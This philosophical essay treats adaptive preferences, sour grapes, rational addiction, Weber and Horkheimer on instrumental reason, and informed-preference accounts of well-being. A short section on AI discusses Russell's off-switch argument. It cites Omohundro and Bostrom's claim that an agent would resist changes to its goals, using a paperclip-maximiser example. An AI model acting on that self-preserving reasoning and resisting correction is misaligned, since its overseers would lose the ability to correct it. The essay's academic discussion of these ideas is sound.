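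In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, Elster (2016) uses the example of the fox to criticise utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. They would have to conclude that the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him.

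Some people who adjust to their circumstances are unlike the fox. A violinist who loses a finger might take up conducting and work at learning to love it. Elster calls this character planning, and he considers it good for autonomy, or at least not bad in the way that sour grapes are. He notes that planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, whereas adapters like the fox tend to run down what they can't have, often more than they need to. Colburn points out that these are only tendencies. If we are going to condemn the fox and admire the violinist, we need to know what distinguishes them.

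Elster distinguishes adaptation from planning in three ways, and Colburn finds fault with each. First, Elster calls adaptation "a purely causal process", but planning has causes too. Second, he says that adaptation happens without a person's awareness, but so does the formation of most wants, including the desire to eat and to sleep, and nobody thinks those are suspect. Third, he says that drives shape the fox's preferences, while meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, shape the planner's. Colburn replies with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and also wants not to have such disobedient wants. If the second want quietly extinguishes the first, a meta-preference has shaped her preferences, but she doesn't seem any freer as a result.

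Colburn's own answer is that adaptation depends on covert influence, meaning that the person can't be aware of what really explains the preference while it operates. The fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he accepted that he despises them only because they hang too high. But the violinist can know exactly why she took up conducting and enjoy it just as much.

This is a better test than Elster's, and we can apply it without first deciding whether grapes or conducting are worth wanting. But it detects only one sort of fault. A person may understand how poverty lowered her hopes and still have low hopes. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats Elster's mechanism, an unconscious response to the pain of wanting what one can't have, as one of several forms of adaptation.

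### Deprivation and the widows of Bengal

Sen's evidence that people adapt to deprivation includes a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among the widowers, 45.6 per cent rated their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent". Yet widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition.

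Readers usually get these figures second or third hand. Course notes from Pomona College, for example, take them from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who took them from a 1984 book by Sen. The original source appears to be Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). The women may have had other priorities, as the Pomona notes point out. They may also have compared themselves with other widows, or thought it improper to complain to an official. The investigators asked the widows how healthy they were, not what they wanted, and a woman could call her health good and still want very much to eat better. So the survey is good evidence that self-reports can hide deprivation, but weaker evidence that deprivation had changed anyone's preferences.

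*Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) argues that people who see no prospect of change may limit their desires to what seems possible. This protects them from constant disappointment, and Sen says that it "would make good sense" given how they see their situation. He criticises utilitarians who measure how well people are doing by whether their desires are satisfied. He insists that an overworked and underfed woman is deprived even if she wants little more than she has. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) likewise holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

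Low expectations can also make a deprived person's position worse. Sen describes a household as a mixture of cooperation and conflict, since its members all gain by living together but must divide the gains. He borrows from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed that two bargainers should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have if they failed to agree. Sen adds that a bargain may depend on what people perceive their interests to be, and a woman who has learned to think mainly of her family may hardly perceive her own.

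For example, suppose a husband and wife have 12 units of food to divide, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. If each cares only about their own share, the product of their utilities is highest when each gets 6 (6 × 6 = 36). Now suppose the wife values each unit her husband eats as much as a quarter of a unit for herself, while he still values only his own share.

| Wife's share | Husband's share | Gain as she perceives it | Gain as he perceives it | Product |
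|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 45 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.75 | 7 | 47.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.25 | 9 | 47.25 |

Nash's rule now gives her 4 units and him 8. Both have bargained rationally, and she eats a third less than before. The trouble comes from one-sided caring, particularly if she cares in this way because women in her position have always eaten less. Caring about a husband isn't a distortion in itself, and if he had cared equally about her, they would have split the food evenly.

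Sen reports a case of this sort from Maria Mies's study of lace makers in Narsapur, in southern India. The women's lace sold on the world market, but because they made it at home, supposedly in their spare time, they saw it as a supplement to their husbands' work. According to Mies, this left them unable to bargain for a fair wage. By contrast, most of the women cigarette workers Zarina Bhatty interviewed in Allahabad said their families treated them better because of their earnings.

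Sen also compares five regions of Africa and Asia. Where more women worked outside the home relative to men, women tended to live longer relative to men. The regions rank in the same order on both measures, except that southern Asia and northern Africa swap the bottom two places. Sen doesn't treat this as conclusive, and a comparison of five regions that differ in many other ways can't show much about cause.

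### Are adaptive preferences irrational?

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. People's preferences generally respond to what they have chosen and lived with before, so he starts by presuming that adaptive preferences are as good as any others. In his view, the person's own appraisal separates the rational ones from the irrational ones. If the violinist reflects on her love of conducting and endorses it, it doesn't matter that she would never have acquired it if she still had all ten fingers.

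That seems right about the violinist, and it avoids condescending to most people, since nearly everyone's ambitions have adjusted to their talents and opportunities. But Friedman's obedient wife is a problem for Bruckner, because when she reflects, she endorses her obedience and disowns her reluctance to wash the dishes. If deprivation has also shaped the standards she reflects with, her endorsement is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Bruckner accepts that not every kind of reflection is enough, since people could also reflectively endorse circular preferences, and he leaves others to work out which kind is.

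Serene Khader objects in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that observers often see a deprived woman accept something bad and infer that she lacks autonomy, when she may be making a careful trade-off among poor options. If a mother eats last so that her children can eat, her choice shows only that she would rather go hungry herself than have them go hungry. To learn what she thinks of hunger itself, an observer would have to offer her enough food for everyone. The standard theory describes her correctly in such a case, and the problem is that her options are poor.

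Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but reserves it for preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that arose under conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably change under better conditions. This definition avoids calling anyone irrational, and it gives outsiders a reason to improve people's options and talk to them before overruling their choices. It also requires a view about what flourishing is, so a Humean can accept much of what Khader recommends but can't regard the definition as a neutral description of a person's psychology.

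### Rational addiction

Deprivation makes people want less, while addiction seems to make them want a thing more the more of it they have had. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that an addict may nevertheless be maximising her utility, while fully aware of what is happening to her.

They extended the method that Stigler and Becker had applied to music, where past listening builds up a stock that affects present enjoyment. In the case of a harmful addiction, the stock has two effects. It makes the person worse off whatever she does now, and it increases the difference that another dose makes, which she feels as craving. In yearly steps, if S is this year's stock, c is what she consumes this year and δ is the share of the stock that wears off, then

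next year's stock = (1 − δ) × S + c.

The person foresees all of this and chooses the consumption pattern that gives her the highest total utility over her life, with later years counting for less than earlier ones.

For example, suppose a woman's utility each year depends only on whether she smokes that year and whether she smoked the year before.

| | She abstains this year | She smokes this year |
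|---|---|---|
| She didn't smoke last year | 10 | 14 |
| She smoked last year | 0 | 9 |

Smoking adds 4 for a newcomer and 9 for an established smoker, who is worse off than the newcomer whether or not she smokes. Suppose the woman gives each year 0.85 times the weight of the year before. If she has never smoked, not starting is worth 10 ÷ 0.15, or about 66.7, while starting and carrying on is worth 14 + 0.85 × (9 ÷ 0.15), or 65, so she shouldn't start. If she smoked last year, carrying on is worth 60 and stopping for good about 56.7, so she should carry on.

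A more patient person, who gives each year 0.95 of the weight of the year before, would never start, and would quit if she had already started. Someone who gives each year only 0.75 of the weight of the year before would start, knowing what would follow.

The woman in the middle shows how manipulation can work without deception. A tobacco company gives her enough free cigarettes for a first year, perhaps when all her friends are smoking. Her expected total falls from 66.7 to 60, and the company gains a customer. It is now rational for her to keep buying cigarettes, since the calculation does not depend on how she came to smoke.

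### Cigarettes and milk

Becker and Murphy's theory predicts that smokers who look ahead should smoke less this year if they expect cigarettes to cost more next year, because they will want to have a weaker craving when the price rises. Economists can test this because smokers who act purely from habit would respond to past and present prices but not to future ones.

In a 1994 paper, Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy looked for this effect in annual cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985. They estimated how consumption in one year depends on that year's price and on consumption in the years before and after. An elasticity is the percentage change in consumption for each 1 per cent rise in price.

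| A 10 per cent price rise that lasts | When consumption changes | Change in consumption | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| permanently | in the short run | −4% | −0.4 |
| permanently | in the long run | −7.5% | −0.75 |
| one year | that year | −3% | −0.3 |
| one year | the year before | −0.6% | −0.06 |
| one year | the year after | −1.5% | −0.15 |

The small fall in smoking in the year before the price rise is the evidence of foresight, since habit alone can't explain it. The long-run response is almost twice the short-run one, as expected if smoking less now weakens later cravings. However, the same estimates implied that smokers discount the future implausibly heavily, and Becker and his colleagues concluded that the discount rate couldn't be determined from the data.

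In 2004 Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same kind of test to foods that nobody considers addictive. Milk, eggs and oranges all came out as rational addictions. This happens because a country's milk consumption changes slowly, so this year's figure resembles both last year's and next year's, even if no milk drinker is planning anything. In simulations with invented data, Auld and Grootendorst found that this kind of persistence alone is often enough for the test to indicate rational addiction. They concluded that researchers will often be unable to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence using such figures.

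This undermines the inference from aggregate sales to rational planning, but not everything in the cigarette study. Smokers do buy fewer cigarettes when the price goes up, which counts against the simple view that addicts are helpless. Better evidence of foresight comes from Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, who reported in 2001 that smoking fell after American states passed a tax increase but before they imposed it. But this foresight is also compatible with Gruber and Kőszegi's own model, in which people foresee their cravings but give extra weight to the present, so they plan to quit next month and, when next month comes, put it off for another month. Smokers who pay for help in resisting their cravings fit this model better than they fit Becker and Murphy's. Gruber and Kőszegi calculated that, if their model is right, the best tax on a packet would be at least a dollar higher, because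 it would protect smokers from themselves.

Becker and Murphy showed that craving and foresight are compatible, so an addict need not be incoherent. That does not settle whether her craving is a distortion. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants the drug but wants even more not to act on that desire. If we record only her overall ranking of taking the drug and abstaining, we lose the conflict that makes her unwilling. Sen suggested that one person may need several rankings. This would let us record the conflict, but we would then have to say which ranking represents her own values.

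### Institutions that reason only about means

People also acquire ends from the institutions they work in. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber distinguished two kinds of rational action. An action is instrumentally rational when someone uses her expectations about things and other people to pursue ends she has weighed up. It is value-rational when she does it because she consciously believes in the value of doing it, whatever its chances of success. For example, a pacifist acts value-rationally if she goes to prison rather than fight, knowing that her refusal won't shorten the war.

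Weber added that the more absolute a value becomes for someone, the less she considers the consequences of acting on it, and so the more irrational she looks from the instrumental standpoint. A decision theorist needn't agree, because a pacifist who cares about refusing to fight may well maximise her expected utility by going to prison. But this describes her commitment without assessing it, and the same reasoning would apply to a fanatic.

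Weber thought that modern offices and firms had become extraordinarily good at instrumental reasoning. He observed that a well-ordered bureaucracy keeps working smoothly when an enemy occupies the country, because its officials serve whoever controls it. He also noticed that people can turn means into ends, as when they continue a rainmaking ritual for its own sake.

Max Horkheimer, a philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, turned these observations into an accusation. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), he contrasted "subjective reason", which finds means to purposes that people more or less take for granted, with an older "objective reason", which Plato and others believed could show which purposes are worth having.

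1. Modern people have come to regard subjective reason as the whole of reason.
2. If it is, no aim is more reasonable than another, except as a means to something else.
3. Defenders of justice or tolerance can then appeal only to people's interests or habits.
4. So when oppression is profitable and people have got used to it, a society that thinks this way has no reason to give against it, and powerful groups will choose its ends.

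Horkheimer thought a society that reasons only about means can't judge its own ends, however skilfully it pursues them. But he didn't think people could simply go back to Plato.

The argument moves too quickly from what reason can do to what people can do. Even if Hume's view of reason is correct, people can condemn oppression out of sympathy for its victims and organise against it. It is also doubtful that Horkheimer's first premise describes any whole society, since legislatures, courts and families argue about ends all the time. Jürgen Habermas, a later member of Horkheimer's own school, replied more systematically in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He argued that people trying to agree on a rule have to offer reasons that others could accept, and that this is as real a use of reason as calculating means. Horkheimer had overlooked it because he was looking at offices and markets.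 A Humean would answer that such arguments succeed only among people who already share some concerns, which brings back the original dispute about ends.

Habermas's reply works better for societies than for particular institutions within them. In the early 2000s, the British government told hospitals in England to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients had to wait outside in ambulances because the clock didn't start until they entered the department. The government wanted prompt treatment, but the target it set was slightly different because it left out this wait. A manager who kept patients outside was using an effective means to the end her superiors had set. She needn't have been cruel, deprived or addicted, and she may have known what she was doing.

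### Machines with the wrong objective

Designers of artificial agents run the same risk when they write down an objective. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) reports that the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines a perfectly rational agent as decision theorists do, although perfect rationality is an unrealistic goal in most environments. Russell himself objected in *Human Compatible* (2019) that such a machine will competently pursue a wrongly specified objective, and that greater competence will make the results worse. He compares its designers to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

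Russell proposes that the machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to a plan being worth 1 to the machine's owner and 0.4 to it being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.2. If the machine first gives her the chance to switch it off, and she knows which plans she would like, the expected value rises to 0.6, because she will stop the bad ones. This is Good's theorem about free evidence again, with the owner's decision as the evidence. One objection is that behaviour may be too ambiguous to show the machine what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed in 2018 that even favouring simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that people are systematically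 trying to frustrate their own preferences. A machine that watched a smoker light up every morning would need some further assumption to tell whether to bring him cigarettes or help him quit.

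## Can better information and reflection correct a person's values?

The simplest remedy for a poisoner's distorted values would be to change them directly. Suppose a chemist offers him a free pill that would make him want his patients to live. He has already used the infallible test, so he knows which drug cures and which kills. If he refuses the pill, he will give the lethal drug. If he takes it, he will have the doctor's utilities and give the cure.

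| | What happens to the patient | Utility by his present values | Utility by the values he would then have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | he dies | 1 | 1 |
| Take the pill | he recovers completely | 0 | 1 |

The poisoner refuses the pill because someone who maximises expected utility ranks outcomes by the utilities they have when they choose, and by his present utilities the pill leads to the worst outcome. If being just as satisfied afterwards were a good reason to take it, as the chemist might argue, everyone ought to want a pill that made them delighted with whatever was going to happen anyway.

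The doctor would refuse the opposite pill for the same reason, and most people would think she was right. The argument gives an agent a reason to keep its values whether they are good or bad. Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later Bostrom, applied it to machines. It implies that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would resist a change of goal, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

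One exception is a poisoner who is already disgusted by his hatred and cares more about being rid of it than about the death. For him, "the patient recovers and I no longer hate him" has a higher utility than "the patient dies and I go on hating". Someone could object that we described this man wrongly at the start, since his overall preferences always favoured the pill. That seems right, and it means the pill gives him what he wanted all along.

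The poisoner might also be unsure what he values. If he suspects that he is only angry and will be sorry tomorrow, he has a reason to wait, and perhaps to take the pill if he doesn't trust himself to wait. Finally, changing his values may serve the values he has now. A would-be diplomat who finds foreign-policy papers dull has a reason to become someone who enjoys them, because she would then read more of them. Similarly, the poisoner would take the pill if a colleague promised to kill two other patients in return.

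None of this helps with a poisoner who is sure of his values, likes having them and would gain nothing by changing them. To reform him without a pill, we would need something he already has reason to accept, and the truth is the obvious candidate.

### Desires that survive the facts

Information clearly improves some desires. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged, then learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. A Humean can accept this example because the underlying desire to see the guilty punished stays the same.

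The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that facts could correct a person's desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. The therapist may not use rewards, prestige or evaluative language, so she can describe lung disease to a smoker in detail but can't call him a fool for smoking.

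In an essay for Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998), Brandt explained why reflection might correct a person's desires. Evolution has made some events pleasant, because creatures that didn't enjoy them would not have survived. People come to want other kinds of event that have accompanied pleasant ones, just as a dog comes to like the sound of its dish. Brandt makes an exception for bodily needs such as thirst, which depend on the body's chemistry. But a desire learned by association may have come from a misleading one, and reflecting on the facts can then weaken the desire.

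He listed seven defects that reflection can correct. A person may have formed an inadequate picture of the thing she wants, overlooked its unpleasant side, or failed to distinguish it from something similar. Her beliefs about it may be false or unjustified. A temporary state such as hunger may have influenced her. She may have generalised from an abnormal case, or picked up the preference from her teachers' suggestions.

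Suppose the poisoner hates this patient because his voice resembles that of a stepfather who used to beat the poisoner. He knows the patient is someone else, so he has no false belief for Hume to correct, and he wants the death for its own sake. Brandt's therapy might still work. If the poisoner repeatedly and vividly pictures the patient as a stranger who has never hurt anyone, his hatred may fade without anybody telling him it is wrong.

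He may not agree to the therapy, though. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply, because it assumes that the evidence won't change what a person wants. If the poisoner thinks the therapy has a 30 per cent chance of curing him of his hatred, it lowers his expected utility by his present values from 1 to 0.7, so he has the same kind of reason to refuse it as he has to refuse the pill, but a weaker one.

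Allan Gibbard objected in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vivid information can also spoil a sound preference. Someone who pictured in detail the insides of the other diners' stomachs might never want to eat in company again. An honest official may stay honest partly because he doesn't dwell on what a bribe would buy. If he imagined the house and the holidays vividly enough, he might take the money. He already knew everything important, and most people wouldn't think he had become more rational.

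Facts about digestion are relevant to whether to dine with friends under Brandt's definition, because he counted information as relevant if being aware of it would affect what the person wanted, and these facts do. To exclude them, he would have to distinguish changes that correct a desire from changes that merely disturb it, and he had hoped to do without such a standard. His definition is also lenient towards stubborn desires, since it counts the hatred left by the stepfather's beatings as rational if no facts could shift it.

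### True preferences and antisocial ones

The economist John Harsanyi needed to distinguish rational from irrational wants for a different purpose. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he defended a form of utilitarianism on which society should maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences. He accepted what he called preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her. But he thought it absurd that we should be as obliged to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones.

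Harsanyi's solution was to separate a person's manifest preferences, which her behaviour shows, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He later called these true preferences informed preferences, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for drug B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Drug A would cure him and B would do almost nothing, so his informed preference is for A.

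In such cases the correction is easy to defend, because Ron would thank anyone who made it. Harsanyi also respects considered choices that most people wouldn't make. He expects most dying patients to want painkillers, but mentions that Freud refused strong ones so he could think clearly.

The later paper adds that preferences must be genuine, which takes more than being well informed. Harsanyi excludes the apparent preferences of people who wash their hands compulsively, and of people who have persuaded themselves that they like whatever is fashionable. A compulsive hand-washer may know everything about germs, so we can discount her preference only if we can tell which of her wants are really hers.

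Harsanyi also thought some preferences should have no influence on social choices, even if they are true preferences. Suppose the patient's survival is worth 10 to him, and twelve neighbours, who know all the facts and have thought calmly about them, would each gain 1 from watching him die. (Harsanyi believed we can compare people's utilities, though many economists disagree.) Adding up the utilities favours the death by 12 to 10. Harsanyi would leave out the neighbours' 12, because he excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

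His reason is that utilitarian duties come from goodwill towards other people, and no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige anyone to help him hurt someone else out of malice. The neighbours still belong to the moral community, but the hostile part of their personalities has "no claim for a hearing".

The move from manifest to true preferences would already have removed any malice in the neighbours that more knowledge or calmer thought could remove. Harsanyi needs a further rule for the malice that remains, and he justifies it morally, by what people owe each other, without finding any mistake in the neighbours' reasoning. The rule doesn't change their utility functions, so each neighbour can still maximise his expected utility by buying a ticket.

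Harsanyi acknowledged that J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view. Smart thought that a sadist's pleasure is bad only because of its effects, so a sadist who enjoys an imaginary torture is better off than a miserable sadist. Antisocial preferences are also hard to identify. Two voters may both want to tax yachts, one because she thinks great inequality is unjust and the other because he envies his neighbour's yacht. Harsanyi mentioned the philosopher Leonard Nelson's proposal to ignore all illegitimate interests, but Nelson gave no clear criterion for them, and neither did Harsanyi.

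### Could anyone know enough?

Philosophers have also used informed preferences to define well-being, meaning what is good for a person. This is a different task from judging whether her values are rational, but the proposals face similar problems. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) shows how each version of the theory was meant to fix the one before.

1. Something is good for a person if she desires it. This fails if she wants a drug without knowing what it will do to her.
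2. It is good for her if she would desire it when fully informed about it and its consequences. But she might not understand the information, or might not know what else she could have.
3. It is good for her if she would desire it after experiencing every life open to her, with the intelligence to understand them all and no mistakes about means.
4. It is good for her if that fully informed self, considering her actual situation, would want her to want it.

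The fourth version, proposed by Peter Railton in 1986, handles a case where the third fails. An uneducated labourer's informed self might have learned mathematics and want above all to prove difficult theorems, but a book of such theorems would be of little use to the labourer. Railton instead asks what the informed self would want for the labourer.

Shemmer replies that we then need to know how the informed self decides what to recommend. People often want others to do things for the wanter's benefit alone, as when a man wants his neighbour to sweep their shared path. The informed self must therefore wish his actual self well. But if wishing him well means wanting to increase his well-being, the definition is circular. Shemmer also imagines an informed self who has a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He would want his actual self to convert, although the actual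 self may have no good reason to. Shemmer tries adding a requirement that the actual self could in principle reasonably accept the advice. He concludes that even the best version of the theory conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary by the writer Gwern, presents his argument as a dilemma. If the informed self only reads about the possible lives, she misses what only experience could teach her. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones, so someone who remembers being a duchess can't discover what a first banquet is like for a labourer. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but then she would have many conflicting verdicts, each from a different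 outlook, and no obvious way to weigh them.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a similar doubt about whether one person could appreciate every life available to her. As Shemmer explains, experiencing an event from one point of view rules out experiencing it from a conflicting one. Nobody can experience a funeral as both a devout nun and a convinced atheist at once. Rosati also points out that a person might not care what her informed self wants, because she might not regard someone so changed as herself. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related remark that the limitations the theory removes help shape how people value things. Choosing a career, for example, matters partly because nobody has time for all of them.

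Several replies relax the demand that the informed self be perfect. Gwern argues that every method of judging lives can go wrong, so we can allow the informed self some mistakes and gaps in her knowledge. One commenter argues that we don't need to know everything to see that a woman who spends her only day alive reading a good book has a better day than a man who spends his being attacked by baboons. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis, proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa, also in 2006, doubted that knowing what a life feels like is itself a judgement of its value. If it isn't, someone might assess a life without taking up the point of view of the person living it.

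These replies seem good enough for most practical decisions. But if the informed self can be mistaken, her wanting something can't be what makes it good. Her preferences are then only evidence, and defenders of the theory still need to explain what they are evidence for.

In a related argument from 2005, David Enoch asked why we should correct a person's desires first if they determine what is good for her. He compared desires to a watch. We change a watch's batteries because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and there would be no reason to change the batteries. One reply is that people themselves don't want to act on ignorant desires. That is a good reason to correct Ron's request for drug B, but it doesn't apply to someone who welcomes information about drugs yet would rather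 keep his hatred.

### Preferences about preferences

A person who can't learn enough from facts to correct her values might still find a standard in her own attitudes. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires move them to act. He called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire.

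A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. The unwilling addict, by contrast, wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls that kind of second-order desire a volition, and calls anyone who has none a "wanton".

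Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that one preference ranking per person is too few, and suggested adding a meta-ranking, which orders the different preferences a person might have. A woman may prefer steak to lentils but wish she preferred lentils. An ordinary utility function shows only that she will order the steak, while a meta-ranking also includes her wish to prefer lentils.

Sen had used this idea in 1974 to discuss the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent. If both acted as though they most wanted to keep faith with each other, they would stay silent and get out sooner. So even by their present, selfish preferences, they would both do better with different ones. The idea doesn't require selfishness, though, and Sen thought a morality could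 itself be a ranking of preference rankings.

A meta-ranking can therefore give someone a reason to take the pill. If the poisoner ranks the doctor's preferences above his own, his hatred is a fault by his own standard. But he may approve of his hatred and rank it first.

The higher ranking can also be worse than the desires it ranks low. Jonathan Bennett's "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) discusses an example. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, though he has grown up believing that this is theft. He believes he ought to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he can't do it. He lies to the men hunting for runaway slaves and thinks himself weak for it. Huck might well take a pill that brought his sympathies into line with his principles, and he would then turn Jim in.

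Asking whether Huck endorses his principles at a third level may not help, because slavery may have shaped that level too. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should have special authority. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series of levels by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. That may explain which desires are most fully hers, but it doesn't show that they are good, since Huck might have committed himself decisively to handing Jim over.

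Robert Nozick proposed 23 conditions on rational preferences in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). A rational person satisfies the usual axioms, for example, and prefers that her preferences satisfy them. She also wants whatever she needs to be able to make choices. Since she has to be alive to choose, wanting to be dead for no reason is irrational. Some conditions concern how a preference arose and whether that process is reliable.

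These conditions go further than Hume would have allowed, but a critic could question even the example about death. Someone with no other preferences would lose nothing by her own standards if she died. A poisoner could also meet the condition easily, since he needs only himself, and not his patient, to be alive in order to make choices.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has revived Elster's distinction between thin rationality, which takes a person's goals as given, and broad rationality, which also examines them. Progress Focused's *A Plea for Broad Rationality* gives the example of a politician who uses fear to bring down a democracy. He is rational in the thin sense but not in the broad sense, because dictatorships are bad for human flourishing and usually end badly for dictators.

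Information about the fate of past dictators could change the politician's mind if he hopes to die peacefully in bed, but the harm to other people's flourishing will change his mind only if he already cares about that harm.

The page also cites a 2009 study by Christopher Niemiec, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci as evidence that people who pursue money, fame and admiration generally have lower well-being than people who pursue personal growth, close relationships and health. This could help someone who wants fame because she expects it to make her happy, although unhappy people may also be more likely to seek fame.

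### The sadist who knows everything

A sadist might know exactly what he is doing, since torturing someone effectively requires an accurate idea of what hurts. But in an online debate about decision theory, the philosopher David Pearce argued that a sadist must be missing something. Another participant admitted that he had burned ants with a magnifying glass and enjoyed it partly because they suffered, and said that no fact would change his mind. Pearce replied that if the participant found the ants' panic enjoyable, he had misunderstood it, because panic isn't enjoyable for whoever is panicking.

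Pearce's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An ideally rational agent represents the whole world accurately, and the world includes what each creature's experiences are like.
2. Nobody can fully represent another creature's agony without feeling its urgency.
3. So an ideally rational agent would feel the urgency of everyone's suffering, and would have no reason to give her own more weight just because it is easier for her to know about.

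On this view, human callousness is a kind of ignorance that people can't yet cure, because they have no direct access to one another's minds.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the second step. He argued that pain feels urgent because of what it does in the mind of whoever feels it, and that another mind could understand this completely without being affected in the same way. A machine that wanted only paperclips could know exactly how miserable it was making people and carry on without caring.

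Another participant separated two questions: whether suffering can exist without any wish for it to stop, and whether someone has to undergo an experience to know all about it. Pearce needs the first answer to be no and the second to be yes. Even then, a mind that felt another's pain might confine it to one small part of itself and not let it affect its decisions. Pearce's remark that some drugs cause bliss without desire also seems to count against him. If pleasure can occur without desire, it is less obvious that pain must always motivate.

 

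Many people are cruel only because they don't picture their victims, and Pearce's proposal would probably reform them. But his argument works only if full knowledge would move every possible mind, and Yudkowsky's reply gives good reason to doubt that. Even someone who felt a victim's pain might try to get rid of the feeling instead of helping. And if a poisoner used a painless drug, the victim would feel no agony for the poisoner to misunderstand.

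### Is there a rational chooser inside?

Economists face a practical version of these problems when they advise governments. They have traditionally judged policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, but experiments show that preferences often depend on irrelevant details. Many economists treat the resulting inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what each person would have chosen without the mistake. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

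Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that preference purification rests on a false picture of the mind. One of their examples is an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given a mug and said whether they would sell it for the same sums. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money. The choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12, and the sellers at $7.12.

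In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to eat a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. It seems irrational for the time of choosing to matter so much, but we can't infer from this whether the mug is really worth $3.12 or $7.12 to someone, or whether a worker really prefers an apple to a Mars bar.

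Infante and his colleagues accept that mistakes are easier to identify in some cases. If two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has probably made a mistake. We can say so because we can rank the two offers by price, independently of what she thinks, whereas we have no similar way to rank apples and Mars bars.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want governments to "nudge" people towards better choices, say they aim to make people better off by their own judgement. They count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this standard with an imaginary man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like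 an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter. It isn't clear why SuperReasoner would be immune to this, since none of his extra abilities would help him decide how much to want cake.

Infante and his colleagues argue that assuming he would be immune means imagining a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of psychological quirks. Economists have described the shell in detail, but they haven't explained how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

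The same assumption affects a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. If the answers violate expected utility theory, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker propose correcting them. They fit a model that allows for two common tendencies, misjudging the weight of probabilities and minding losses more than equal gains, then remove both and use the utilities that remain. This gives the doctor a definite utility for a partial cure. But if the patient really does mind losses more than equal gains, that utility reflects values slightly different from the patient's own.

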